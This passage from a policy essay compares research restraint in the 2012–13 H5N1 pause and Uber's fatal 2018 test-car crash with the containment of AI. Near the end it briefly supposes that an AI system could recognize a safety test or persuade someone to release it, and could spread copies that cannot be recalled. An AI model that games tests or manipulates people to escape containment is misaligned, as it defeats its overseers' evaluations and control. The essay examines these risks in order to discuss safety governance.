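Not all the scientists thought the work was too dangerous to share. Two of those who signed, Peter Palese and Adolfo García-Sastre, were among those who petitioned the government at about the same time to allow full publication. One stated purpose of the pause was to explain the benefits of the research and the precautions already in place. Researchers may accept a short pause to calm the public and avoid harsher rules, even if they think the fears are exaggerated.

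The organizers extended the pause so that governments could review their safety requirements. In October, after almost eight months, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that the work was essential for preparing for a pandemic. They wanted researchers to resume if their governments and institutions approved. The scientists ended the pause themselves in January 2013, after about a year, six times as long as planned. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared in their letter *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that the pause had achieved its aims in some countries and had nearly achieved them in others.

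The researchers did not give competition as a reason for resuming. But they wanted to do the research and also decided when it would resume, which is a conflict of interest even without rivals. Governments had not agreed on what counted as safe. Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced level 3 laboratory, while Canada's public health agency required level 4, the highest. A scientist in the stricter country would need a more expensive laboratory, and a competitor elsewhere could go ahead in the meantime. This is a mild form of the problem that one developer's restraint does not stop the others from going ahead.

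### Uber's test cars

Simulated driving cannot prepare a car for everything, so companies also test unfinished driverless cars on public roads, usually with a person at the wheel. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona.

The National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change erased the record of her earlier movements, so the software could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The operator was streaming a television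 show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

Several safeguards might have prevented the death, but Uber had weakened or removed them.

| Safeguard | Before the crash | Uber's reason | When tests resumed |
|--|--|--|--|
| Volvo's built-in emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's software drove | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | On, with Uber's radar using other frequencies |
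| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed by one second, and not used merely to soften a crash | Avoiding false alarms and letting the operator take over | No delay, and used to soften a crash |
| Second person in the car | Removed about five months earlier | A new tablet simplified the work, and Uber could run more cars | Restored |
| Camera facing the operator | Installed, but supervisors rarely checked the video | None given | Automatic alerts to the operator and a supervisor |

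Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed the pedestrian's decision to cross there, Arizona's weak oversight, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's driverless-car division had no safety department or safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in the field. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the organization "unfortunately did not make safety the top priority".

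The NTSB's findings and its analysis of Uber's safety culture do not mention competition. The closest evidence is Uber's explanation that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road. Uber did have competitors, since several dozen developers were testing cars around the country, but a company without rivals would also want more cars on the road if it hoped to finish sooner. The case is good evidence that a developer will give up safeguards to do more testing, but it does little to show that Uber did so because of its rivals.

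Testing became more restricted after the crash because everybody could see the failure. Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days after the crash. Uber resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. By then its engineers had worked with Volvo to make Volvo's braking system compatible with Uber's. Since the problem was solvable, Uber could probably have kept Volvo's system on earlier.

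The crash had less effect on other companies. In late 2019 they could still test in Arizona as Uber had, with one operator and without submitting an application. Pennsylvania had more success with a voluntary permit, which all six developers testing there applied for. State officials told the NTSB that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval. Developers may accept a voluntary rule if it earns them the public's trust and places little burden on them.

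### How AI differs

The most important difference between AI and genetic engineering is that a company can keep a microbe contained and still sell what the microbe makes. Lilly grew its bacteria in tanks and sold the insulin it extracted from them. According to a history by the FDA, the American drug regulator, the bacteria needed such particular nutrients that they could not have survived outside the laboratory. Containment protected the public without making the insulin less useful to patients.

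The history of insulin is encouraging for AI that produces answers, because an answer such as a mathematical proof can leave a sealed system much as purified insulin did. It is far less encouraging for AI that acts, because much of an agent's value may lie in its access to the world, and its developer has no comparable product to sell while the agent stays confined.

Containing microbes also became cheaper because scientists learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. AI researchers might find that the danger is greater than they feared. They also have to keep repeating their tests because developers release new and more capable models every few months, whereas a laboratory can use the same strain of bacteria for years. Unlike bacteria, an AI system could recognize a safety test or persuade someone to release it.

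Those who could enforce restraint also had more power in biology. The NIH could take away a scientist's grants, but leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, who often reward speed. The influenza researchers were a small group with no product to sell and gave up about a year of experiments, while an AI company that paused for a year could lose tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

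Driverless cars are closer to AI agents, since they too earn nothing while they are confined. But a car crash happens in one place and leaves evidence. The NTSB could reconstruct Uber's failure second by second, and Uber could correct its software before driving again. An AI that acts through the internet could do harm in many places before anyone noticed, and its developers might not be able to recall every copy. Restoring safeguards only after the first serious accident may then be too late.
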